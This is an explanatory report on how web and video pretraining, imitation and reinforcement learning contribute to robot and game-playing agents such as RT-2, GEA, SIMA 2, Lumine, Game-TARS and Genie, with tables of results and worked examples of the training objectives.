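An agent trained from scratch on robot recordings learns only the words and objects in those recordings. If the recordings include no instruction to pick up a strawberry, the agent cannot connect the word with the fruit. A network pretrained on captioned web images has already learned that connection. Fine-tuning can then link the objects it recognises to arm movements, so a grasp learned on apples may also work on a strawberry.

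DeepMind's *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea by fine-tuning large vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text, on demonstrations that 13 robots had collected over 17 months in an office kitchen. The resulting vision-language-action model receives a camera image and a question about what the robot should do, and outputs eight whole numbers, such as "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255". One number indicates whether the task is finished. The other seven give the hand's change in position and rotation and how far to open the gripper, each as one of 256 levels.

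The team compared three ways of training a version with five billion parameters, testing each on objects, backgrounds and rooms that were not in the robot data:

| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| Robot data only, from random weights | 9% |
| Pretrained, then fine-tuned on robot data | 42% |
| Pretrained, then trained on robot and web data together | 44% |

The gap between 9% and 42% probably overstates the value of pretraining, because five billion parameters is a lot to train on kitchen demonstrations alone. RT-1, an earlier controller with only 35 million parameters, is a fairer comparison. It learned from the same demonstrations and did about half as well as the main RT-2 models in unfamiliar conditions. However, RT-1 already used a pretrained language model to read its instructions, so this comparison leaves out part of the benefit. Pretraining at least doubled success in these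 tests, but measuring its full benefit would require a well-chosen network with no pretraining.

The gains were larger when the instructions required knowledge that the demonstrations lacked. Brohan and colleagues asked the robots to move an apple to the number 3, move a can to the person with glasses, or follow a command in Spanish. The best RT-2 model succeeded more than three times as often as RT-1. Of the two kinds of vision-language model, the one with more mathematics in its pretraining did better on instructions involving sums, even though it was much smaller. Both had learned from the same robot data, so this is good evidence that the knowledge came from pretraining.

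Web pretraining helped RT-2 use a familiar grasp on an unfamiliar object, but its physical skills remained those in the robot demonstrations. Its size also made it slow. The largest version had 55 billion parameters, ran on remote computers and chose only one to three actions per second.

### Which pretrained weights help, and what RL adds

Apple's Generalist Embodied Agent (GEA) allowed a closer examination of these contributions. In *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents*, Szot, Mazoure and colleagues (2024) trained one network to control robot arms, move around simulated houses, play video games and operate phone apps. They started with LLaVA-OneVision, an open vision-language model, fine-tuned it on 2.2 million recordings of successful attempts, and then used RL in three of the domains.

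A vision-language model has one part that processes images and another that processes language. Szot and colleagues tested what pretraining each part contributed by resetting one or both to random weights before fine-tuning. They used a version with 500 million parameters and about a third of the recordings.

| Starting weights | Picking up objects in a simulated house | Simulated robot arm | Procgen video games | Android apps | BabyAI grid world |
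|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts pretrained | 57.0% | 48.0% | 24.5% | 50.5% | 84.7% |
| Only vision pretrained | 34.5% | 13.0% | 24.5% | 28.3% | 70.6% |
| Only language pretrained | 9.5% | 0% | 7.6% | 26.4% | 49.4% |
| Neither pretrained | 9.0% | 0% | 7.4% | 14.1% | 44.4% |

Pretrained language weights alone barely helped agents pick up objects, control a robot arm or play video games. Szot and colleagues suggest that the recordings lacked the variety needed to teach the vision part from scratch. When the vision part was also pretrained, the language weights helped a great deal, raising the success rate with the robot arm from 13% to 48%, but they still added nothing in the video games. Knowledge from text therefore helps an agent most when the task depends on that knowledge and the agent can already recognize what the text refers to.

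RL produced another large improvement. In the full seven-billion-parameter GEA, it raised success at picking up objects from 60.5% to 82.5% and the Procgen score from 36.1% to 44.0%. On a planning task in which the agent rearranges a house according to written instructions, success rose from 15.5% to 50.0%. Average performance in the domains without RL hardly changed, rising from 69.5% to 70.5%.

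Practice helped so much because the recordings contained only successful attempts, with few examples of recovering from a mistake. A small error could take the agent into a situation it had never seen, where it was likely to make another. During RL, the agent made its own errors and could learn to correct them. In a test with the smaller model on the object-picking task, live practice with RL increased success from 57% to 83%. Fine-tuning the agent on 10,000 of its own successful attempts made it worse, and so did RL on a fixed set of 10,000 successes and failures.

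Web pretraining did not solve the exploration problem by itself, though. When Szot and colleagues skipped the recordings and applied RL directly to the vision-language model, it performed worse than with imitation alone. A model that can recognize an apple may still have almost no chance of producing the right series of joint movements. The recordings supplied the action sequences that the web data lacked. Many of them came from agents trained with RL, including the demonstrations for picking up objects, for the planning task and for both sets of video games. GEA thus learned some skills by imitating agents that had learned them from reward, much as Gato had.

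Further training can also destroy what pretraining provided. In VPT, the early stages of RL reward chopping wood, and an agent practising that may lose its ability to make a pickaxe before it can use it. Baker and colleagues counteracted this with a penalty that grows as the agent's action probabilities move away from those of the pretrained policy. Without the penalty, progress stopped after about 100,000 games and the agent never got beyond crafting tables. GEA's training continued imitation of recordings during RL for a similar purpose, and RT-2's training still included web images and text while the network learned to control a robot.

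### Does experience of many games help with a new one?

VPT learned from a single game. NVIDIA's *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) extended video pretraining to more than 1,000 games and tested the agent on games it had not seen. The team needed no inverse dynamics model because they found videos that show the player's controller in a corner of the screen, with the pressed buttons lit up. They trained a network to read these displays and collected 40,000 hours of play labeled with the player's actions. They hid the displays from the policy so that it could not learn to copy the buttons from the picture.

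To test transfer, the NitroGen team removed one game from the pretraining data, pretrained the model on the rest, and fine-tuned it on a limited amount of recorded play from the missing game. They compared it with an identical network trained from scratch on the same recordings with the same computing budget. In the two games tested, pretraining improved the completion rate by an average of 10% in a game seen from above at an angle and 25% in a 3D action role-playing game. These are relative gains, so a 25% improvement would raise a completion rate of 40% to 50%.

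The type of task mattered even more. With 30 hours of recordings from the 3D game, pretraining improved combat by 52% and navigation by 25%, but tasks involving rules unique to the game by only 5%. Combat and navigation are similar in many games, but an agent has to learn a game's unique rules from that game. The 3D game probably benefited more because action role-playing games made up over a third of the pretraining data.

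NitroGen's results are a clearer sign of transfer between games than Gato's, but they do not show whether pretraining helps with exploration, because both networks learned by imitation and neither had to find a reward. The policy processes one frame at a time, takes no written instructions and cannot plan far ahead. Magne and colleagues regard it as a base for later training with language and RL.

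### Robots in 2026

The VPT, RT-2 and GEA experiments date from 2022 to 2024 and used much weaker models than those available now. They are still useful because they isolate the effect of pretraining, but they are a poor guide to what current robots can do.

DeepMind has since replaced RT-2 with models named after Gemini, its main foundation model. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a July release aimed at controlling a robot's whole body, performing delicate hand movements and getting robots to work together. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model so far, with better dexterity, reliability and safety. InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026) also lists faster learning. These goals go beyond those of RT-2's time, when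 recognising an unfamiliar object was itself a notable result.

Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, has made progress on a weakness of RT-2, its lack of new physical skills. Earlier robot models often struggled even with instructions from their training data unless developers fine-tuned them for each task. *π0.7* (2026) presents a model that matches these fine-tuned models on a range of delicate tasks and also follows new commands. The paper covers tests on several types of robot, including tasks that need speed. The model enabled one robot to fold laundry without any recordings of that robot doing so, and it could use unfamiliar kitchen appliances. The company describes these results as first signs that a robot model can recombine skills.

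Physical Intelligence's model combines Gemma 3, Google's pretrained four-billion-parameter model, with an 860-million-parameter network that produces the movements, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. The company credits the way it trained the model more than the architecture. The laundry result is therefore probably due to both web knowledge and experience with other robots, and it does not isolate the effect of either.

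Reinforcement learning (RL) has returned in robotics too, as a stage after pretraining. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence released π*0.6, which uses RL to make an existing general policy faster and more reliable at real-world tasks. In *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), which announced an October service for outside developers, the company says pretrained robot models greatly reduce the data and effort needed for a new task or robot. Users of the service still have to upload their own recordings and fine-tune.

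OpenAI is betting that general models will need even less robot-specific training. It closed its original robotics team in 2020, and its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba later cited a shortage of robot data and a more efficient route to general AI. The company put more of its effort into language models and did not set up a new robotics team until 2024. In November 2026, Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that OpenAI had moved those researchers into other groups because its general models, including GPT-6 Astra, could be applied directly to robots. At the start of the year, its researchers had expected to build on video models such as Sora instead. Cost may also have influenced the decision, since OpenAI was under pressure to cut its losses and had already dropped Sora. Still, GPT-6 Astra can perform some robot tasks directly, whereas RT-2 needed fine-tuning on robot demonstrations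 before it could act at all.

### Did the field do things in the wrong order?

OpenAI returned to robotics through language models, and two researchers think the whole field should have taken that route to agents. In *The Second Half*, Shunyu Yao divides RL into an algorithm, an environment and priors, meaning what the agent knows before it starts. Researchers spent most of their effort on algorithms such as DQN. Yao argues that this was the wrong emphasis, because priors turned out to matter most and came from language pretraining, which has little to do with RL.

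Andrej Karpathy made a similar argument in his October 2025 interview with Patel. He thinks OpenAI's Universe project came too early, because its agents seldom found a reward and used a lot of computing power to learn very little. In his view, they needed the representations a network learns in pretraining, and he notes that developers now build computer-using agents on top of language models.

The controlled experiments largely support this diagnosis. VPT's agent learned almost nothing from reward when it started from random weights, but found diamonds when the same kind of training followed imitation. In GEA, RL worked well only after the web-trained model had been trained on recorded actions. The order that succeeded in both cases was broad pretraining, then imitation of relevant behaviour, then training on reward. Yao's emphasis on language fits GEA and the robot models better than VPT,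 whose useful prior came from videos of people playing.

It is also easier to say in hindsight that the field had the order wrong. Nobody in 2016 could have fine-tuned a large vision-language model to play games, because none existed. Researchers could have put more effort into building one, as LeCun's cake comparison implied, but a team that wanted to train agents that year had to use what was available. OpenAI had said in its Universe announcement that imitating people before starting RL helped.

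Pretraining did not help on every task. A model with no earlier training did best on the Atari game Boxing, one of Gato's held-out tasks. RT-2 was much larger than RT-1 and had learned far more about the world, but it was no better at tasks from its robot training data, apparently because enough demonstrations of the exact task made the extra knowledge unnecessary. Web knowledge helped when conditions changed, which matters more for a general agent than for a machine that repeats one job.

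Specialists also beat GEA on some tasks despite its pretraining. On Atari, GEA scored 32.7% of the expert level, while an agent that learned from recorded play with rewards scored 85%. On ManiSkill, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, GEA succeeded 13.6% of the time, while a specialist trained with imitation and RL succeeded 47.8% of the time. GEA received no RL in either domain, and its pretraining did not make up for that. The pretraining may still have been useful, since GEA might have caught up if it had also been trained with RL in these domains.

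AlphaZero needed no human examples, but learning Go by self-play avoided most of the exploration problem. One side wins every game of Go, so even random play produces a result to learn from, and playing against itself gave AlphaZero an opponent of its own strength at every stage. A robot learning to fold shirts has no such opponent, and it may never fold one by moving at random.

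## How do the SIMA agents play 3D games, and how well?

An agent that presses keys at random makes almost no progress in a modern 3D game, so DeepMind trained its SIMA agents (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agents) mainly on recordings of people playing. Both versions see only the screen, act only through a keyboard and mouse, and follow instructions in ordinary language. SIMA 1 (2024) could carry out short commands in several games. SIMA 2 (2025), which DeepMind built on Gemini, succeeds about twice as often as SIMA 1 and can do some tasks in games it did not train on.

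### SIMA 1: imitating people across many games

Google DeepMind (2024) presented SIMA 1 as a shift from agents for individual games to one that follows instructions in many games. The aim was to carry out a user's typed instructions, such as "go to your ship" or "cut the potato", rather than to win or get high scores. The technical report, *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024), lists seven commercial games and four research simulations. The games include No Man's Sky, about exploring planets by spaceship, and Goat Simulator 3, in which the player is a goat that wreaks havoc.

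These games are poorly suited to the RL that DeepMind had used on Atari and in XLand. They have no built-in signal that the player has followed an instruction. Each running copy of a game needs a graphics processor, so the team could not run thousands at once, and the games don't pause while the agent computes its next move. SIMA 1 instead learned by imitating recordings of people playing. Some played freely, and the team added written instructions to the recordings afterwards. Others worked in pairs, with one person giving instructions and the other carrying them out.

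SIMA 1 combines two pretrained vision networks with parts trained from scratch. One vision network, SPARC, had learned to match details of images to text, and the other, Phenaki, had learned to predict video. The team fine-tuned both on game images. The language component was one of the parts trained from scratch, so the agent learned its vocabulary only from the game recordings. The agent outputs eight actions at a time. Most of its training instructions take less than about ten seconds to complete.

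Imitation can make an agent ignore its instructions. If most players who see a tree chop it down, the agent may do the same whatever the user asks. SIMA 1 counters this by running its policy twice, with and without the instruction, and exaggerating the difference:

$$\ell_{\text{guided}}=\ell(\text{image, instruction})+\lambda\,\big[\ell(\text{image, instruction})-\ell(\text{image})\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the score the network gives an action before it converts scores into probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the only actions are "forward" and "left", with scores of 3 and 1 when there is no instruction. The instruction "turn left" changes the scores to 2 and 2, so each action has a 50% probability. With $\lambda=1$, the guided scores are 1 and 3, and the probability of turning left rises to 88%. This technique clearly improved performance in the research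 simulations.

### SIMA 1 against specialists and people

Abi Raad and colleagues tested the agent on 1,485 tasks in seven of the environments. Software checked the result where it could, for example by reading a message on the screen. For other tasks, usually five experienced players watched a recording and judged whether the agent had succeeded. They failed the agent if it did something irrelevant before completing the task.

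The team also trained a specialist for each environment, using the same pretrained vision networks but only that environment's recordings. SIMA 1 beat the specialists by 67% on average, in relative terms. Gato, by contrast, had played Atari worse than a network trained on Atari alone. SIMA 1 probably gained from sharing one network across games because its games have more in common. All of them involve moving through a 3D world with a mouse and keyboard, and in most of them the left mouse button grabs or uses an object.

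Tests on games left out of training support this explanation. For each environment, the team trained an agent on all the other environments. These agents could follow general instructions such as "go down the hill" but were worse at skills specific to the new game. In Goat Simulator 3, the agent that hadn't trained on the game scored about as well as the specialist, though they were good at different things. The specialist had little data to learn from, so matching it is less impressive than it sounds.

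Replacing the pretrained vision networks with one trained from scratch made the agent much worse overall, though in three of the seven environments the difference was small enough to be due to chance. An agent that never received instructions did very badly, which confirms that the tests measured whether the agent followed instructions, not just whether it played plausibly.

On a separate set of tasks in No Man's Sky, most of which took seconds, SIMA 1 succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 60% for experienced human players and 11% for the agent without instructions. The human players lost marks for actions such as opening a menu they didn't need.

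### What DeepMind changed in SIMA 2

SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, one of the smaller and faster Gemini models, fine-tuned to play games. The SIMA Team chose a small model because the agent has to respond quickly. According to *SIMA 2*, the agent receives 720p screen images and can use 96 keys, the mouse buttons and relative mouse movements. It writes its actions as text in a fixed format, and a simple program converts the text into key presses and mouse movements. The same stream of text can also contain private reasoning and replies to the user, and the model chooses what to produce at each step.

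Training had three main ingredients:

1. **Human play.** Most of the data consists of recorded games, split into short stretches that each have one instruction. This teaches the model to move, aim and use menus.
2. **"Bridge" data.** Recordings show what players did but not what they were thinking. The team took a fairly small number of good examples and had the larger Gemini Pro model write reasoning and dialogue to fit them. These examples teach the model to connect a request with a plan and a plan with key presses.
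3. **Reinforcement learning.** The team then collected tasks with checkable outcomes. Each consists of a saved game, an instruction and a program that verifies success. The model attempts them and receives a reward for completing the task or correctly answering a question about the scene, with extra rewards on some tasks for following instructions closely.

The team also mixed some of Gemini's original training data into the fine-tuning on play and bridge data, which they found crucial for preserving the model's existing abilities. For the RL stage, they removed tasks that a person could not finish in the time allowed.

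One weakness of the bridge data is that Gemini Pro wrote the reasoning after the actions had taken place, so its explanation is plausible but may not be the player's real reason. *Game-TARS* (2025) describes a game agent from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The researchers instead asked people to think aloud as they played, because they considered it nearly impossible to reconstruct a player's thoughts accurately from a recording.

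### From "ripe tomato" to a key press

In one of the SIMA Team's examples, the screen shows a street of houses and the instruction is "Go to the house colored like a ripe tomato." SIMA 2 receives this text along with recent frames of the game. It first writes a line of reasoning identifying the red house down the street on the right as the target. It then tells the user where it is going and writes its next few actions.

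*Lumine* (2025), on another ByteDance agent, gives an example of action text that starts with "92 0 0; Shift W". The first number turns the view 92 units to the right, and the two keys make the character dash forward. Later in the same line, the letter F opens a treasure chest. SIMA 2 also writes keyboard and mouse actions as text, but in its own format. To reach the red house, it must turn the view with the mouse and hold down the key for walking. The model then reads the new frames from the game and writes more actions, repeating this until it judges that it has arrived.

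As with RT-2, the knowledge (here, that ripe tomatoes are red) came from pretraining, and SIMA 2 learned the movements from the recordings. It also follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although its game recordings were only in English, and it treats an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji as a request to chop down a tree. A user can also draw on a picture of the game to mark a place or an object. SIMA 1 could not have followed instructions like these, so these abilities are the clearest sign of what pretraining on language added.

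### Results in the training games

In the environments it was trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 on average and came close to human players experienced in each game. The comparison with SIMA 1 somewhat favours SIMA 2, because SIMA 1 had not been trained on three of the games (Hydroneer, Wobbly Life and Space Engineers). DeepMind's announcement of *SIMA 2* notes that SIMA 1's scores in this comparison come from a new and much harder set of tests. In some, a message has to stay on the screen for several seconds before the task counts as done, or the agent has to stop acting once it has finished. Others give several instructions in a row, and the agent must complete them all.

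The time limits make the agent look closer to human level than it otherwise would. Some limits were as short as three seconds, and people often ran out of time because they weren't paying attention at the start or struggled with the controls. People did better when the team removed the limits. The untimed result is a better measure of who knows how to do the task, though the timed one may matter more to someone who wants an agent to respond immediately.

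SIMA 2 almost matched people at interacting with things and managing objects. It was further behind at gathering resources and in combat, which includes hunting. In the Viking game Valheim, a hunter has to crouch, approach a deer from downwind and strike quickly. If the deer runs, the hunter has to make split-second decisions during the chase. An agent therefore needs speed and precision as well as knowledge of how to hunt.

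Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, called SIMA 2 an interesting result, according to NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. He said earlier attempts to train one system to play multiple games had not succeeded, and that playing in real time from images alone is "hard mode". He was open-minded about DeepMind's hope that these skills will transfer to robots, but added that the real world is "both harder and easier" than video games.

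### Games it had not trained on

The SIMA Team tested SIMA 1 and SIMA 2 in two games that neither agent had trained on. The games were ASKA, a Viking survival game, and Minecraft, using a set of tasks called MineDojo. SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in each game. Of 50 types of Minecraft task, such as collecting coal or fighting a zombie, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 types and SIMA 1 in two. The team tried each type from 15 starting points, and a type counts even if the agent failed from some of them, so 26 of 50 types does not mean a 52% success rate.

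The SIMA training data included no Minecraft, but Gemini's pretraining data surely did, since the web is full of material about the game. The team chose Minecraft partly to find out whether the agent could use that knowledge. ASKA is a better test of how the agent handles an unfamiliar game, because it only became available in June 2024 and Gemini's pretraining data included much less about it. In one ASKA test, SIMA 2 looked around for a campfire, spotted what might be one in the distance, and walked over to check. SIMA 1 failed to find the campfire, although it had encountered campfires in other games.

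For comparison, the team recruited people who played video games but had never tried Minecraft or ASKA, and gave them written instructions on the basic controls and rules. On their first attempts, these players succeeded about 19% of the time on 16 Minecraft tasks and 32% on 25 ASKA tasks. The team concluded that SIMA 2 was approaching the level of a first-time player in these games.

They also warned against reading much into a direct comparison. The people mostly failed because they ran out of time, while the agents failed because they explored badly. The human scores also come from a small selection of the tasks. Most importantly, people learned so quickly that they no longer counted as beginners after two or three tasks. The comparison therefore measures people at their weakest. SIMA 2 has a short memory and no comparable way to improve within a session, although the team later trained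 it on its own attempts at ASKA.

SIMA 2 also got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, a story-based game about cleaning up a planet, with a person telling it what to do at each stage. It had never used the game's suction tool, but it inferred from the words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" on the screen that it should hold down the left mouse button. This demonstration was not scored, but it suggests that being able to read helps an agent in a new game, since designers put such hints on the screen for human beginners.

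### Could Gemini play without the game training?

The SIMA Team also tested ordinary Gemini models that had not trained on SIMA's data. Even after considerable work on the prompts, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of the automatically checked tasks in the training games, and the more capable Gemini Pro on 7.0%. The models could not reliably use objects in the games through a keyboard and mouse, even though they could presumably explain what those objects were for.

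ByteDance's researchers found something similar when they tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models on simple tasks in Genshin Impact, a large open-world game. To make the tasks easier for these models, they supplied ready-made commands, such as one for turning by a given angle, and paused the game while the models computed. Their own model, Lumine, was much smaller and played without pauses, but it clearly beat them all, even before it was trained to follow instructions.

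Pretraining alone therefore did not enable the models of 2025 to control a 3D game. To test whether game training alone would suffice, the team would have to train SIMA 2's network from random weights on the same game data, and they did not report doing so. SIMA 1 offers a partial comparison, because it had no pretrained language model and succeeded about half as often. But it also had a different design, different training data and no RL stage, so the gap can't be credited to Gemini alone. The older forecast expected general AI to learn chiefly from reward. SIMA 2 did learn from reward, but only after two stages of imitation, and nobody outside DeepMind can tell how much RL contributed because the published game scores don't separate its effect from that of the human recordings.

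### What the game training cost

The SIMA Team cite earlier work in which training on actions alone destroyed a model's ability to hold a conversation. To see how much SIMA 2 had lost, they checked it on three tests and reported how far its scores fell relative to those of the original Gemini model:

| Test | After imitation | After imitation and RL |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
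| AIME (competition mathematics) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

The team call this "only a minor regression". That is fair compared with a model that can no longer converse, but generous for the mathematics and science results. If the original model answered 60% of the science questions correctly, a relative loss of 19.5% would lower that to about 48%, a drop many users would notice in a general assistant. The team did not publish the underlying scores or margins of error, so it is hard to tell how much of each change is noise.

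Their other claim, that RL caused no significant further loss, is better supported. RL lowered the programming and science scores somewhat but recovered part of the loss in mathematics. The average loss stayed at around 15%, and most of it came from imitation learning.

DeepMind can partly avoid this drawback by using two models. In one set-up, Gemini Pro watched the game at a slower pace, kept a written summary of events so far and gave SIMA 2 instructions in plain language. Together, the models built a campfire by following a multi-step diagram, and obeyed a user who told them at the start to do the opposite of every later instruction. The larger model keeps all of its knowledge, and SIMA 2 only has to handle the controls. The set-up also compensates for SIMA 2's limited memory, which the team lists as a weakness. The team also lists long tasks, precise actions and understanding complex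 3D scenes as weaknesses.

### ByteDance's agents: longer missions and more games

Lumine, which ByteDance presented in the same month as SIMA 2, played for hours without new instructions from a person. It is based on Qwen2-VL-7B, an open Chinese vision-language model with seven billion parameters. The researchers trained it by imitation in three stages, first on 1,731 hours of people playing Genshin Impact, then on 200 hours with written instructions, and finally on 15 hours to which annotators had added the player's likely thoughts. It processes five images per second and updates its key presses 30 times per second.

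The order in which Lumine's skills appeared suggests which are hard to learn by imitation. With less than 100 hours of recordings, it could pick up nearby objects and talk to characters. At around 1,000 hours, it could fight and use menus reliably. Navigation and puzzles that depend on the game's special rules took the most data. In the final tests, Lumine completed more than 80% of simple tasks in each of four categories.

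Training on the 15 hours of written thoughts greatly improved Lumine's performance on longer missions. The researchers split the first act of the story into five parts and ran each three times. Lumine succeeded in 14 of the 15 runs, compared with 10 for the version trained without the thoughts, which tended to stray toward enemies or puzzles and lose track of its destination. This suggests that reasoning written after the event can still be useful training data, despite the objection in *Game-TARS*.

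| Mission | In Lumine's training? | Lumine's time | People's average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genshin Impact, Act I | Yes, with written thoughts | 56 minutes | 78 minutes (new players), 53 minutes (experts) |
| Genshin Impact, Acts II and III | Yes, without written thoughts | 4.7 hours | 3.6 hours (experts) |
| Wuthering Waves, first two missions | No | 107 minutes | 101 minutes (new players) |
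| Honkai: Star Rail, first chapter | No | 7 hours | 4.7 hours (new players) |

The human times for the two new games come from only five people, some of whom skipped the dialogue while others explored. Even so, Lumine was trained on one game and could finish long missions in two others. It helped that Wuthering Waves is very similar to Genshin Impact and that Honkai: Star Rail shares some of its controls. Lumine still pressed keys that did something else in the new game, and it beat the final boss in Honkai: Star Rail only after lowering the difficulty. In Black Myth: Wukong, a harder game with realistic graphics, it could not complete longer tasks, and it sometimes mistook gameplay for a cutscene and waited for it to end.

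Lumine can play successfully for hours without needing to plan that far ahead, because Genshin Impact marks the next destination on the screen, making a long mission largely a series of short ones. Lumine's memory holds the last four seconds of play and its most recent written thought. When the direct path to a marker was blocked, it would start on a detour, then turn back towards the marker once the reason for the detour was no longer in its memory. In a region it had not trained on, Lumine accidentally switched off the marker and wandered for about two hours before finding the menu to turn it back on.

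ByteDance's other agent, Game-TARS, trained on many more games. Its data included over 20,000 hours of play, along with ordinary images and text and recordings of other agents writing programs and using websites. The researchers had to deal with a quirk of recorded play, which is that people often hold down a key for a long time. More than 90% of the recorded actions simply repeat the previous one, so a network can make very good predictions by always repeating itself. Game-TARS gives each repeated action a smaller weight in training:

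$$w=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k-1}$$

Here $k$ is the number of steps in a row with the same action. Ten steps of walking forward get weights of 1, ½, ¼ and so on, which add up to about 2 instead of 10. The step where the player stops or turns gets the full weight of 1, so training puts more emphasis on learning when to change actions.

On a set of more than 800 Minecraft tasks, Game-TARS succeeded at 72% of those involving exploration and objects, compared with about 42% for the best earlier agents. It succeeded at 55% of menu tasks, compared with about 37%, and 66% of combat tasks, compared with about 32%. These scores are not comparable with SIMA 2's, because the tasks were different and Game-TARS had trained on a lot of Minecraft.

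The more informative result is that training on other kinds of data improved performance in Minecraft. A version with less varied training succeeded at 42% of the Minecraft tasks. Adding 200 billion tokens of data from other games raised this to 65%, and adding images, text and recordings of non-game agents raised it to 72%. Gato had shown little sign that training in one domain helped in another, so this is considerably better evidence for the idea behind Gato. But each addition also meant more training overall, so the variety of the data may not explain the whole gain.

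Game-TARS also did well in games it had not trained on. In tests based on the shooting game Doom, it beat GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on almost every map. It also outscored first-time human players in two of four browser games, but the researchers paused the browser games while the model computed, and the human players did not need these pauses.

More reasoning did not always help. When Game-TARS wrote out its thoughts very often, its score in the number puzzle 2048 rose from 445 to 986, but its score in Doom fell from 13.2 to 7.2. A version that reasoned only at important moments kept most of the benefit in 2048 and scored 11.5 in Doom. SIMA 2 and Lumine also reason only at some steps, which these results suggest is sensible for fast games.

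### A newer model that plays by writing programs

SIMA 2 seems to be the latest version, and Google DeepMind's website still listed it as the company's SIMA agent in November 2026. DeepMind also doesn't appear to have published scores for its latest general models on SIMA's tests, so the 3.2% and 7.0% are results for the Gemini models of 2025. Today's models are far more capable and might do much better.

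They can get further in Minecraft, at least by a different method. In October 2026, DeepMind researchers reported that four agents running on Gemini 4 Argon had finished the game in 27 hours with no human help. Claudel (2026), in *Des agents IA de Google DeepMind ont bouclé Minecraft en 27 heures*, explains that the agents divided up the work and beat the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy. They played on the easy setting and died 605 times. They wrote programs to control their characters, 2,783 in all, without ever seeing the screen or pressing a key, at an estimated cost of $520, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*.

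Finishing Minecraft takes far more planning than SIMA 2's tasks of harvesting coal or fighting a spider. But because the agents acted through programs, they avoided the hardest part of SIMA 2's work, which is interpreting a 3D scene and moving precisely through it. A general model can therefore complete a very long game without learning to play it as a person does, if the game accepts commands from a program. Most commercial games, unlike Minecraft, do not, so an agent still has to play them using the screen, keyboard and mouse.

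## How does Genie learn a playable world from video?

The SIMA agents learned in games that studios had already built, which limits how many worlds they can practise in. DeepMind's Genie models generate new worlds. Each Genie is a world model, which predicts what an agent will observe next from its past observations and its current action. When a player presses a key, the model generates the next frame, and repeating this many times a second produces something like a video game without a game engine. A 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber popularised the term "world model", according to the Genie researcher Jack Parker-Holder in Google's *Ask a Techspert*.

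Training such a model would be fairly simple if every video came with a record of the player's key presses, but internet video almost never does. The network that filled in the missing keys for OpenAI's Minecraft agents needed some labelled recordings to learn from. *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) used no labels. Its model learns a small set of actions, called latent actions, from changes between frames that the earlier frames don't explain.

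### The three parts of Genie 1

Genie 1 learned from videos of 2D platform games, in which a character runs and jumps between ledges. It consists of three transformer networks.

The video tokenizer compresses each frame into whole numbers. Its encoder turns small patches of the picture into vectors and replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned list of 1,024, known as a codebook. A decoder then tries to redraw the frame from those entries. The token counts that Bruce and colleagues report work out at about 920 tokens for a frame of 160 by 90 pixels. The tokenizer learns with the objective of a VQ-VAE, a standard type of compression network, which is usually written as:

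$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\|\operatorname{sg}[e]-c\|^2+\beta\,\|e-\operatorname{sg}[c]\|^2$$

Here $x$ is the original frame, $\hat{x}$ is the redrawn one, $e$ is the encoder's vector and $c$ is the nearest codebook entry. sg means training treats the quantity in brackets as fixed. Minimising the first term makes the redrawn frame accurate. The other two terms pull the codebook entries and the encoder's vectors towards each other, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the third term.

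The latent action model uses the same kind of objective for a different purpose. Its encoder receives the frames so far and the next frame, and must summarise what changed by choosing one of only eight codes. Its decoder must generate the next frame from the earlier frames and the codes, so information from the actual next frame reaches it only through the code.

The dynamics model is the part that generates the world. It takes the tokens of the past frames and the action codes, and predicts the tokens of the next frame. Training minimises

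$$-\sum_{t=2}^{T}\log p_\theta\left(z_t \mid z_1,\ldots,z_{t-1},\,a_1,\ldots,a_{t-1}\right)$$

where $z_t$ stands for all the tokens of frame $t$ and $a_t$ is the code for the change from frame $t$ to frame $t+1$. This is close to the next-token formula of a language model, with a whole frame in place of a word piece. During training, the team randomly hid at least half of the tokens in the input frames after the first, so the network had to learn to fill gaps. To generate a frame, it starts with every token hidden and fills them in over 25 rounds.

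The team trained the tokenizer first, then trained the latent action model and the dynamics model together. The action codes depended only on how well the latent action model's own decoder predicted the next frame, so errors in the dynamics model did not change them. After training, the latent action model's encoder and decoder are no longer needed. A player supplies a starting image and picks an action code from 0 to 7, and the dynamics model generates the next frame.

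### Why a code comes to mean "left" or "jump"

As a simple example, suppose a frame is a row of pixels, and the character is a single pixel of brightness 1 at position 5. In the training videos, the character moves to position 4 half of the time and to position 6 the other half. A torch flickers elsewhere in the frame, and its pixel is equally likely to have a brightness of 0 or 0.4. The codebook has two codes.

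Without the code, the decoder minimises squared error by predicting averages: half-bright pixels at positions 4 and 6, and a torch at brightness 0.2. The table shows how much each possible use of the code would reduce this error.

| What the code records | What the decoder draws | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Two half-bright characters, average torch | 0.54 |
| The torch | Two half-bright characters, correct torch | 0.50 |
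| The direction of movement | Correct character, average torch | 0.04 |

Training therefore leads the encoder to use the one code it passes to the decoder to describe movement. If the character is at position 5 in the first frame and position 6 in the second, the encoder might learn to choose code B. The decoder receives the first frame and code B and draws the character at 6. If a player picks code B in a new scene where the character is at 9, the character should move to 10.

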